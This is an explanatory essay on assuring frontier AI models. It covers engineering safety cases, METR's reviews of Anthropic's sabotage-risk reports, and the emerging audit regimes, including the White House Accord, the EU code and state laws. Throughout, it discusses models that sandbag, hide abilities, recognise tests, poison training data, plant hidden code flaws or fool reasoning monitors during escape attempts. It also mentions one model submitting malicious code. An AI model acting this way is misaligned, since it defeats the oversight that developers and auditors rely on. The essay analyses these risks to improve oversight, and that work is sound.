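Even an assurer with fresh test results for every model has to decide what conclusion they support. Engineers do this with a safety case, the structured argument mentioned earlier. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and engineers have since adopted them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

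### The parts of a safety case

Many safety standards only list the evidence a developer must produce. The guidelines for software on commercial airliners set 71 objectives for the most critical programs, but Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that they do not explain why meeting those objectives is enough.

A safety case has to include that explanation. The developer states a top claim, such as that an aircraft's brakes are safe enough, and specifies the version and conditions of use it covers, which are called the context. The developer divides the claim into sub-claims, supports them with evidence such as tests and design records, and argues that together these are enough to support the top claim.

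Rushby gives the example of a developer who argues that a part is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The argument holds only if the aircraft has no other mode. An assessor who thought of another, perhaps maintenance with the power on, could undermine the argument without disputing any test results.

Engineers call doubts about a safety case "defeaters". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies one of the leading methods to AI, discusses which defeaters to resolve first and how to gain confidence when some risk must remain. A developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the design, narrow the claim or admit the doubt. In an honest safety case, readers can see which doubts the developer left open.

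### A small safety case for an AI agent

Suppose an AI company wants its programmers to use a new AI agent on its internal network. The top claim might be that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a harmful cyberattack on an outsider in the next six months. The context would specify the model version, the network, and the agent's tools and permissions. The claim would not cover customers' use of the same model.

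The company could argue that the agent is unable to carry out such an attack, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Feakins and colleagues note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published a template for arguing that a model lacks the skills for a cyberattack, and a sketch of an argument that safeguards would control a model. With all three branches, the case might look like this:

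| Branch | Sub-claims | Evidence | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the ability | The tests cover every step of an attack, and the agent did its best in them | Scores on hacking exercises, with brief training first | The agent hid its ability, or gains more from better tools |
| Safeguards would stop an attack | The network has no route out, monitors catch attempts, and staff respond in time | Staged escape attempts | Someone left a connection open, or the monitor accepted the agent's false reasoning |
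| The agent would not try | Its good behaviour in tests carries over to real work | Tests, samples of real use, training records | The agent recognised the tests, or real work contains a temptation that no test included |

One sound branch would be enough. But for the strongest models, the claim of inability probably no longer holds for hacking, since Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in July. The safeguards branch is closest to what engineers do in other industries, and accountants could check much of it.

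A branch holds only if all its sub-claims are true. If it has five sub-claims and the assessor is 95% sure of each, confidence in the branch is only 77% (0.95⁵), assuming the doubts are independent. Extra branches increase confidence in the overall claim. If each of three branches has a 10% chance of being wrong, and those chances are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000.

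But these three branches could easily fail together. An agent that recognises tests might hide its abilities, avoid provoking the monitors and behave well throughout. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance of this, which accounts for about half the doubt in each branch. The chance that all three fail is then about 5%, fifty times higher than if they failed independently. An attack would not necessarily follow, but to support its claim of 1 in 10,000, the company would have to show that the chance of an attack was under 0.2% even if all three failed.

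Those percentages are invented, and real ones would be largely guesswork. Rushby finds no generally agreed way to assess arguments that fall short of proof. The calculation still helps in deciding where to work next. Here, finding out whether the agent recognises tests would strengthen the case more than adding a fourth branch with the same weakness.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York have a more basic complaint, that developers mostly write AI safety cases after the model is finished. In their view, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step in that process. They also found a template that included evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but no argument connecting the two. A developer who followed their advice would start the safety case before training, by considering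 what to leave out of the training data and whether a planned design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

In October 2025 Anthropic published something close to a safety case for two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They considered nine routes to such an outcome, including poisoning the training data of future models and leaving hidden flaws in code for those models to exploit. Three general claims, which correspond roughly to the three branches above, supported the conclusion:

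- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, saw the unredacted report, an internal review of it and some unpublished test data, and interviewed key employees. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low. METR accepted the claim about unreliability but only "mostly" agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that a model might act on a bad aim without writing it down, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would then detect nothing. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were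 limited, a reason that gets weaker with each new model.

METR also disputed Anthropic's view that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak. Anthropic had reasoned that it would use a weak-seeming model less, giving the model fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that a misaligned model might prefer to mislead researchers and wait for a better opportunity.

The review seems to have improved the report. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine, because Anthropic had dealt with many of them. METR also found that the only redactions material to its own assessment were some details about how the models differed from one another, and it agreed that Anthropic had good reason to withhold them.

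METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, the following March. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it found several sub-claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also suspected that evaluation awareness had made the alignment tests less sensitive, and noted some minor misbehaviour that they had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but a developer needs a safety case to decide whether to release a model, so evidence from after release comes too late.

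METR published its reviews of both the original report and Anthropic's revised version, along with the differences between them. In May METR (2026) did the same for Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research. Readers can therefore see what METR objected to before Anthropic made changes. Financial auditors rarely reveal such objections.

In all these cases Anthropic wrote the argument and METR commented on it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR itself assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This arrangement is more independent, because whoever writes the argument has the most say over which hazards it covers.

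### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after fuel reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss.

The aircraft had a safety case. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The inquiry's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many there were. The fatal fire hazard was one of them, and a Ministry of Defence team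 later classed it as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. METR was much more careful about its few weeks of experience with Opus 4.6, but the temptation to rely on a record without incidents is the same.

In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) used the phrase "paper safety" to criticise military safety cases, which were often long, obscure documents written by consultants who might never have visited the aircraft. Few people at the Nimrod's base knew that it had a safety case. Auditors tended to examine the process and ignore the substance. A former inspector had made the same complaint to an earlier railway inquiry, saying that auditors followed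 paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Michael Power described a similar problem in accounting.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable". He recommended that the ministry keep them, but make them shorter and write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The inquiry also proposed renaming them "risk cases", to discourage writers from assuming at the outset that the aircraft is safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry has since rejected risk cases.

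An accountant might have stopped the Nimrod's safety case from going through. Someone with no knowledge of fuel systems could have compared the hazard log with the form that declared the work complete and noticed that 40% of the entries were still open.

### Leveson's charge

Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety researcher cited earlier, believes that the method itself is at fault. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that someone can always produce such an argument, whether or not the system is safe. People who set out to prove safety concentrate on the evidence that supports it, a tendency called confirmation bias. In her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of arguments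 for safety.

The slides also overstate the Nimrod inquiry's findings by saying it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave traced the design flaws to about 1969, and blamed BAE, the ministry's team and QinetiQ for doing the safety case badly.

In *NYTimes*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) argues that reviewers suffer from the same bias as the writers, and that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might invent. Leveson also points to staffing. Norway had about 100 highly educated specialists for 105 offshore oil installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson adds that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records of any industry, relies on prescriptive rules.

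Supporters of safety cases accept part of this. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias credible and concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, but they reject the idea that engineers always write them at the end of development. Tracy White, replying to Leveson in the 2014 thread, argued that prescriptive rules also create bias, because people who have done everything on a list conclude that the system is safe without asking whether the list suited the project. A message in the related thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and that assessors seem to approach it in the same way.

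Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, made the most practical suggestion, which was to test which errors reviewers miss, whether an explicit argument helps or hinders them, and whether telling them that a system is probably safe changes what they find. The results would be directly relevant to AI, where METR has had to review Anthropic's arguments that the risk is very low. Until someone runs those experiments, a developer could reduce the bias by paying a second team to write the strongest argument that the model is dangerous, and giving the reviewer both arguments.

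### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, asked why confirmation bias did not afflict American civil aviation, where manufacturers' own engineers approve some of the work on the regulator's behalf. The 737 MAX, which the regulator certified in 2017, suggests that a similar problem can occur there.

Boeing's engineers did start from hazards. They considered what would happen if MCAS, the flight-control program, pushed the nose down by mistake. They assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds, and so rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". That rating allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor at a time. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor repeatedly triggered the program.

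Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the outcome catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the regulator knew about the result, but the rules did not require them to pass it on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported potential undue pressure. A presentation published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, raises possible causes that a software fix would not remove, including competition with Airbus and a shortage of resources at the regulator.

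Boeing's engineers understood what happens to an aircraft whose nose keeps going down, but they were wrong about how pilots would respond. The people best placed to challenge that assumption worked for Boeing. An accountant would have objected to that lack of independence before reading the analysis.

### Hazards without a theory of failure

Better staffing and stricter rules could fix much of what went wrong with the Nimrod and the 737 MAX, but accountants and engineers would still start from different places. An accountant starts with management's assertion, while an engineer starts with the ways a product could hurt someone and must argue that each is under control. If the company never asserts that its agent will not attack outsiders, an accountant may have no reason to raise the matter, whereas an engineer would list the attack as a hazard and keep it on the list until someone shows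 that it is under control.

Engineers can usually find answers because they know how things break. In many metals, the number of load cycles a part with a growing crack can survive is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the stress. Halving the stress therefore makes the part last about eight times as long, and engineers can check this on small samples before anyone builds an aircraft. Developers of large models have no comparable rule. They can forecast some average measures of performance from the amount of computing used in training, but they cannot calculate how a change in the training data will affect the chance that a model deceives its users. This also limits what Feakins and colleagues' advice can achieve, because a developer can record every decision made during training and still not know which ones made the model safer.

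The engineers' position was already weaker with ordinary software, because so many software accidents come from the flawed requirements mentioned earlier. A large model does not even have a complete specification for an assessor to criticise.

STPA, a hazard analysis method that its creators describe in Communications of the ACM, may be more useful for AI than methods that depend on failure rates. The analyst looks at how parts of a system control one another and asks when each action would be unsafe, including when nothing has broken. Leveson's slides describe an analysis of an American missile defence system that found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of those scenarios, every component was working as intended.

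For an AI agent, an engineer could list actions such as opening accounts, sending messages and running commands on other machines, then block the dangerous ones or require a person's approval for them. The engineer wouldn't need a theory of why the model might take those actions. This method should work well for an agent with a dozen permitted actions, but the list would be far less complete for one that can write and run any program.

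### What accountants would add

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), by specialists who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, lists three ways AI assurance could fail: addressing the wrong risks, using inadequate techniques, and failing to communicate its claims to the public and others. Engineers are better than accountants at choosing which risks to address, but neither profession has adequate techniques for large models. Accountants are probably better at communication because they have long written for outsiders.

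A safety case is written mainly for the operator and the regulator. Leveson points out that much of the detail is proprietary, so the public and independent experts often cannot see it. An auditor's report on a listed company is for investors who will never meet the auditor, and its wording is largely standard. If two auditors give unqualified opinions, readers know roughly what each has concluded. AI risk reports have no such standard wording. METR's 2025 review describes the sabotage risk from Opus 4 as "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section, and a reader cannot tell whether the difference matters. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI audits to follow a standard structure that sets out the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning.

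Engineering standards specify degrees of independence, but accountants have far more detailed rules about shareholdings, fees and personal ties. Some of those rules would transfer easily to AI assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and their auditors, in either direction. This would suit a field where both hire from the same small group of researchers.

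Accountants are also liable for their opinions. An auditor who signed off a company's accounts without reading them, as QinetiQ did with BAE's reports, could lose the right to practise and face a lawsuit. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy newly issued shares can sue the auditor over false figures in the accounts it audited, unless the auditor shows that it investigated reasonably. Some engineers, such as those who put their professional seal on the plans for a bridge, carry a similar responsibility, but no profession yet requires anyone to seal an AI safety case.

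This liability is narrow. Britain's highest court ruled in 1990 that a company's auditor normally owes a duty to the company and its shareholders as a body, not to individual investors, let alone strangers. Under similar rules, a person injured by an AI model would probably have no claim against an auditor.

Extending liability to such people would give assurers a strong reason to be careful, but also a reason to say very little. BDO withheld its opinion on X's riskiest duties when it thought it lacked evidence, and a small nonprofit has much more to fear from a large claim than an international accounting firm does. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practice and victims still have someone to hold responsible.

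## Who will audit the frontier AI companies, and under what rules?

Six frontier AI companies have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and they can choose one from any profession. They made the promise to carry out part of the Accord, which President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has since taken xAI's place in the talks.

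### What the companies signed

The Accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its text fills about a page. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. According to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

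- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

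*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the words about hacking to incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements, though it says lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law.

The internal controls have a wide scope. Monitoring a model's "alignment" should include looking for deception, which SOC 2 does not mention. The outside assessor has the narrower job of judging whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

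That phrase can support two very different audits. Suppose a company runs a monitor to catch models that try to escape from a test environment. An accountant could confirm that the monitor ran every day and that staff answered its alerts. An evaluator could stage 200 escape attempts and count the alerts. If the monitor caught only 120, it would have missed 40% of the attempts despite running exactly as configured. Both assessors could truthfully say they had followed the Accord, so a company that wanted an easy report could hire the accountant.

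### A resemblance to Sarbanes-Oxley

This arrangement resembles what the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires of listed American companies. Managers must assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

| The Accord | Nearest equivalent at a listed company | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Controls over models | Controls over financial reporting | Managers judge financial controls against a published framework. AI companies are still writing their own standards |
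| Internal checking team | Internal audit department | Internal auditors have professional standards on reporting to the board. The Accord leaves the team's place in the company open |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Registered accounting firm | A regulator registers and inspects the accounting firms. Anyone can call themselves an AI evaluator |
| Independent board committee | Audit committee | The audit committee must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. The AI committee need only oversee the work and receive reports |

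The resemblance may not be deliberate. Banks and insurers have long managed risk in similar layers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the government's AI task force and used to run the SEC, but neither role shows who designed the Accord or what they intended.

The differences outside the table are probably more important. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify the company's reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. If the auditor finds even one material weakness in the controls, it must give an adverse opinion on them, which investors can read. Under the Accord, the outsider's report goes to the board committee, and no one is required to publish it.

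Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies, but no equivalent body oversees the auditors of AI companies.

Large listed companies have their accounts audited as well as their controls. Each audit helps with the other, because an auditor who finds a wrong figure in the accounts knows that some control has failed. For an AI company, testing the models would be the equivalent of auditing the accounts. The Accord calls for an opinion on the controls but lets each company decide whether its outside auditor also tests the results those controls are meant to produce.

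Even with the second audit, opinions on controls often miss weaknesses. In 2012 the accounting researchers Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had to restate their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. The rest had told investors, in effect, that their controls worked. An AI company could make the same mistake for years if nothing like a restatement exposed it.

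### The December and January deadlines

The Accord itself set no dates. The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies on 3 December and agreed some with them. Stan lists the commitments that the White House published that evening:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
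| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee, which will review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. Under ISAE 3000, an assurer should confirm that suitable criteria exist before accepting the work. A company could ask its new auditor to help write the standards, but the auditor would then be judging its own work. It would be safer for the auditor to sign the contract in December, leave the drafting to others, and decide in February whether the standards are good enough to audit against.

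The auditors do not have to finish by any set date. A report on the design of the controls could follow within weeks of the January deadline, but a report on whether the controls worked has to cover a period of time. If that period began on 1 February, it would end on 30 April if it lasted three months, or on 31 July if it lasted six. During the same six months of 2026, Anthropic launched or previewed new models on eight separate days.

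Anthropic has a head start, since it chose Accenture as an evaluator in September and METR's access began in October, but it is less clear whether either arrangement would meet the deadline. The Accord calls for companies to "partner with" an "auditor or evaluator", while the December list refers to hiring an auditor. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it fits the Accord's wording better than the list's. It would be perverse if a company had to replace an unpaid evaluator with a paid one to meet a deadline about independence. The task force could prevent this with one sentence of guidance.

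A company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the Accord as "nonbinding". The task force has taken a firmer tone than that. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The government can also put pressure on a company without a new law, as it did in June when its restrictions led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. But such pressure depends on what officials care about at the time, so it is a poor substitute for a rule about what an audit must contain.

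### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for such an audit appeared eight months before the Accord. In it, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much of the company the auditor examines and how much they take on trust. The levels range from a time-limited audit at the lowest to continuous verification at the highest.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Reliance on the company | Recommended use |
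|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavy | A baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to non-public information | Lighter | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, procedures and risks | Lighter still | Pilots only, because it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, closely enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Very little | Later pilots, because it is not yet feasible |

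AAL-1 is already the highest level that audits reach in practice, so AAL-2 would be the natural target for the companies that signed the Accord. The Accord does not mention levels, so a company could meet its commitment with an audit that falls short of AAL-1.

Suppose a company tells its auditor that it has no model more capable than the five it has disclosed. At AAL-1, the auditor might test one of the five and accept the company's word about the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor could interview researchers and read the records of training runs, and might learn of a sixth model from either.

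An auditor at the higher levels would have to consider that the company might have coached the employees and edited the records. Computing use is harder to fake. If the company has 100,000 chips, they provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the declared training runs, experiments and customer services account for 170 million, the company has to explain the other 46 million. Some chips will have been idle or broken, but 46 million chip-hours could also be enough to train an undisclosed model. The auditor would be using electricity and chips the way an accountant uses suppliers' invoices to search for missing debts.

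Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates computing power, to examine the insides of its models, its training process and its governance records, and to interview its staff. Companies will worry about leaks. To address this, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI tool could analyse it and give the auditors a summary. The second method would need care if the tool ran on the company's own model.

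Much of the plan comes from financial auditing. Like reasonable and limited assurance, the AALs indicate how far readers can rely on a conclusion, but they also measure how broadly and deeply the auditor looked. An accountant, by contrast, could give reasonable assurance on one small claim, such as the date of a test, while knowing very little about the company.

Under the plan, auditors choose their own measures, whereas in most attestation they confirm results on tests the company picked. The plan also covers the whole organisation, including models that only staff use. Brundage and colleagues worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model might pass every test when tested alone but become dangerous once staff connect it to a tool that can send money.

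An audit conclusion would come with conditions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer held. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, do a new review after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor settings that change from day to day. This would largely solve the problem of reports that describe outdated models.

AAL-4 is meant to rule out deception by the company. A model that misleads an honest developer is a different problem, and the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game showed that deeper access helps with it only up to a point. An auditor who had ruled out every lie by the company's managers could therefore still be wrong about its model, so a report at the highest level should state separately what the auditor concluded about the company's honesty and about the model's.

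The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work if companies adopted the plan. None of the listed affiliations is an accounting firm. The AICPA's paper, written by and for accountants, concluded that accountants were the right people for the job. Both papers fit Abbott's account of professions competing for control over work. This self-interest is a reason for somebody other than the prospective auditors to decide who qualifies, but not a reason to reject the technical argument.

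### Europe's evaluators

The EU has gone furthest in making outside tests of models part of the law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, but those that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign the code that month, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

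Developers that follow this chapter must test their models for four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also bring in independent external evaluators who have experience testing models and know the risk in question. The code requires this expertise but no professional licence, so a small laboratory could qualify, while an accounting firm without the technical skills would not.

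These evaluators judge the model, so their task is quite different from that of the Accord's auditor. The code also tells developers to use methods that limit the chance of a model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. Few other rules on AI assurance address this problem so directly.

The duty to use outside evaluators has two exceptions. A developer can skip them if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 working days. The second exception is realistic, since few organisations can do the work, but it means that a shortage of evaluators leads to fewer outside tests rather than slower releases. The developer must still allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

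The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate their models or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer cannot choose those experts, so this power is closer to the Gujarat reform than anything in the Accord is.

### American states and the FRONTIER Act

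California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, the law now in force, requires large developers to disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

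New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's approach. It assigns oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long examined banks and insurers. The department may be well suited to this work because bank examiners are used to challenging a company's own account of its risks.

Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly audit. The auditor decides whether the developer "substantially complied" with its own commitments, so a developer could pass with a safety plan that no competent engineer would have approved.

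*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act. A federal law could settle what the Accord leaves open, especially who may act as an auditor and who may discipline a bad one. OpenAI's support is not good evidence for or against the bill, because large companies sometimes back regulation because they think it is right and sometimes because it would burden smaller rivals more.

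### Britain's planned profession

The British government's roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025, considers three ways to raise quality. The government could encourage a profession whose members are certified or registered, certify the processes that assurers use, or have a national body accredit the firms. It has started with the first option, which focuses on the people who do the work.

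The department preferred to begin with the profession because process certification and accreditation both need settled standards to check against, and AI assurance has few. Under the roadmap, a group of industry bodies, professional institutes and others would first develop a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assurers need. The department also promises work on what information companies should give assurers, and an £11 million fund for new methods.

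Britain plans to create a professional body for AI assurance before the law gives its members a specific role, whereas accountants had clients and a legal role before they had professional bodies. Starting early should make it easier to agree on ethics before large fees are at stake. But nobody has to hire a member, and a member who broke the code of ethics could leave and carry on working. More than 500 firms already sell some form of AI assurance in Britain, but most of that work concerns ordinary business systems and would not prepare anyone to examine a frontier model.

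The four approaches give the assurer quite different jobs:

| Route | Who may act | What they judge | Who oversees the assurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Any independent auditor or evaluator | Whether a company's controls work as intended | The company's board committee |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators with the right skills | What the model can do and tends to do | Nobody directly. The AI Office supervises the developer |
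| Illinois law | An auditor the developer hires | Whether the developer substantially complied | State officials enforce the developer's duties |
| UK roadmap | Anyone now, and perhaps registered professionals later | Whatever the client asks for | Eventually a professional body |

A company that operates in all these places could end up with a controls report for Washington, model tests for Brussels and a compliance audit for Illinois. It would save money by hiring one firm for all three. Regulators should be wary of this, because a mistake in one piece of evidence could then appear in three reports that look independent.

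### Who wants the work

The large accounting firms have the staff to start in January, and the Accord's wording suits their methods. Smith and colleagues at EY, which sells assurance, are encouraging boards to oversee AI more actively. Boards that take the advice will probably want more assurance.

These firms also have long-standing ties to the companies. EY has audited the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet, and of Meta for many years, and PwC has done the same for Nvidia. In 2024 PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and in 2025 Deloitte announced that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to more than 470,000 of its people. These ties don't automatically disqualify a firm from AI assurance, and a company's financial auditor can often take on other assurance work if the audit committee approves. But a firm that gave an adverse opinion on a client's models might risk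 losing the much larger fee for auditing the client's accounts. It would be reasonable for the board committee to publish these ties when it announces the appointment.

Technical evaluators know the models better than accounting firms do but have far fewer people. METR alone could not examine all six companies in depth by the spring. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract to one another. An accounting firm might check the records while METR or Apollo Research tested the monitors. If the accounting firm signed the overall conclusion, it would be responsible under ISAE 3000 for tests it might not fully understand. If each organisation signed its own part, readers could see whose judgement they were relying on but would have to combine the two conclusions themselves. Separate signatures seem more honest until accounting firms have partners who can challenge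 an evaluator's work.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start" when speaking to reporters. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing".

Outside critics divide roughly along the same lines. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono sees a path towards self-regulation and calls it a positive step in many ways, though some questions remain. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026) that voluntary commitments are useful but that real safety needs enforceable standards and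 independent oversight. That article appeared two weeks before the signing. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objects that the Accord does not define independence.

### Who would audit the auditors

Most people in this debate accept that somebody should supervise the assurers or do the checking in their place, and they have proposed at least three models.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in July 2026 that the United States lead a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, Rubio-Licht reports, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and gets its money largely from their fees and fines. It can expel a broker, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. An AI body with the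 same powers could be quite strict, but without a government agency above it, it would be a trade association that tests models.

Brundage and colleagues would leave the audits to private firms and create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw a firm's accreditation. They also propose accrediting firms by grade and specialism, so that a firm could qualify to assess cybersecurity without expertise in biological weapons. Their plan addresses the auditors' complaint about vague rules more fully than the other proposals do. It would also let someone read the working papers behind a clean report, including passages that the company had removed from the public version.

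*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would rely much less on private firms. Government agencies and national laboratories would sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, set safeguards for each level, and publish the levels within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as federal supervisors do in large banks and nuclear plants. Companies could not choose a lenient examiner and would face penalties for hiding known risks. However, the hazard levels would depend on the same evaluations that models may recognise as tests. Six months is also a short time to set thresholds, and models have repeatedly passed thresholds earlier than forecasters expected.

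Any of these bodies would take time to build. When Congress created the PCAOB in July 2002, accountants had been auditing companies for more than a century and had extensive standards for it to start from. It began limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003. An equivalent for AI could hardly be ready in time to review the contracts that six companies have promised to sign this month.
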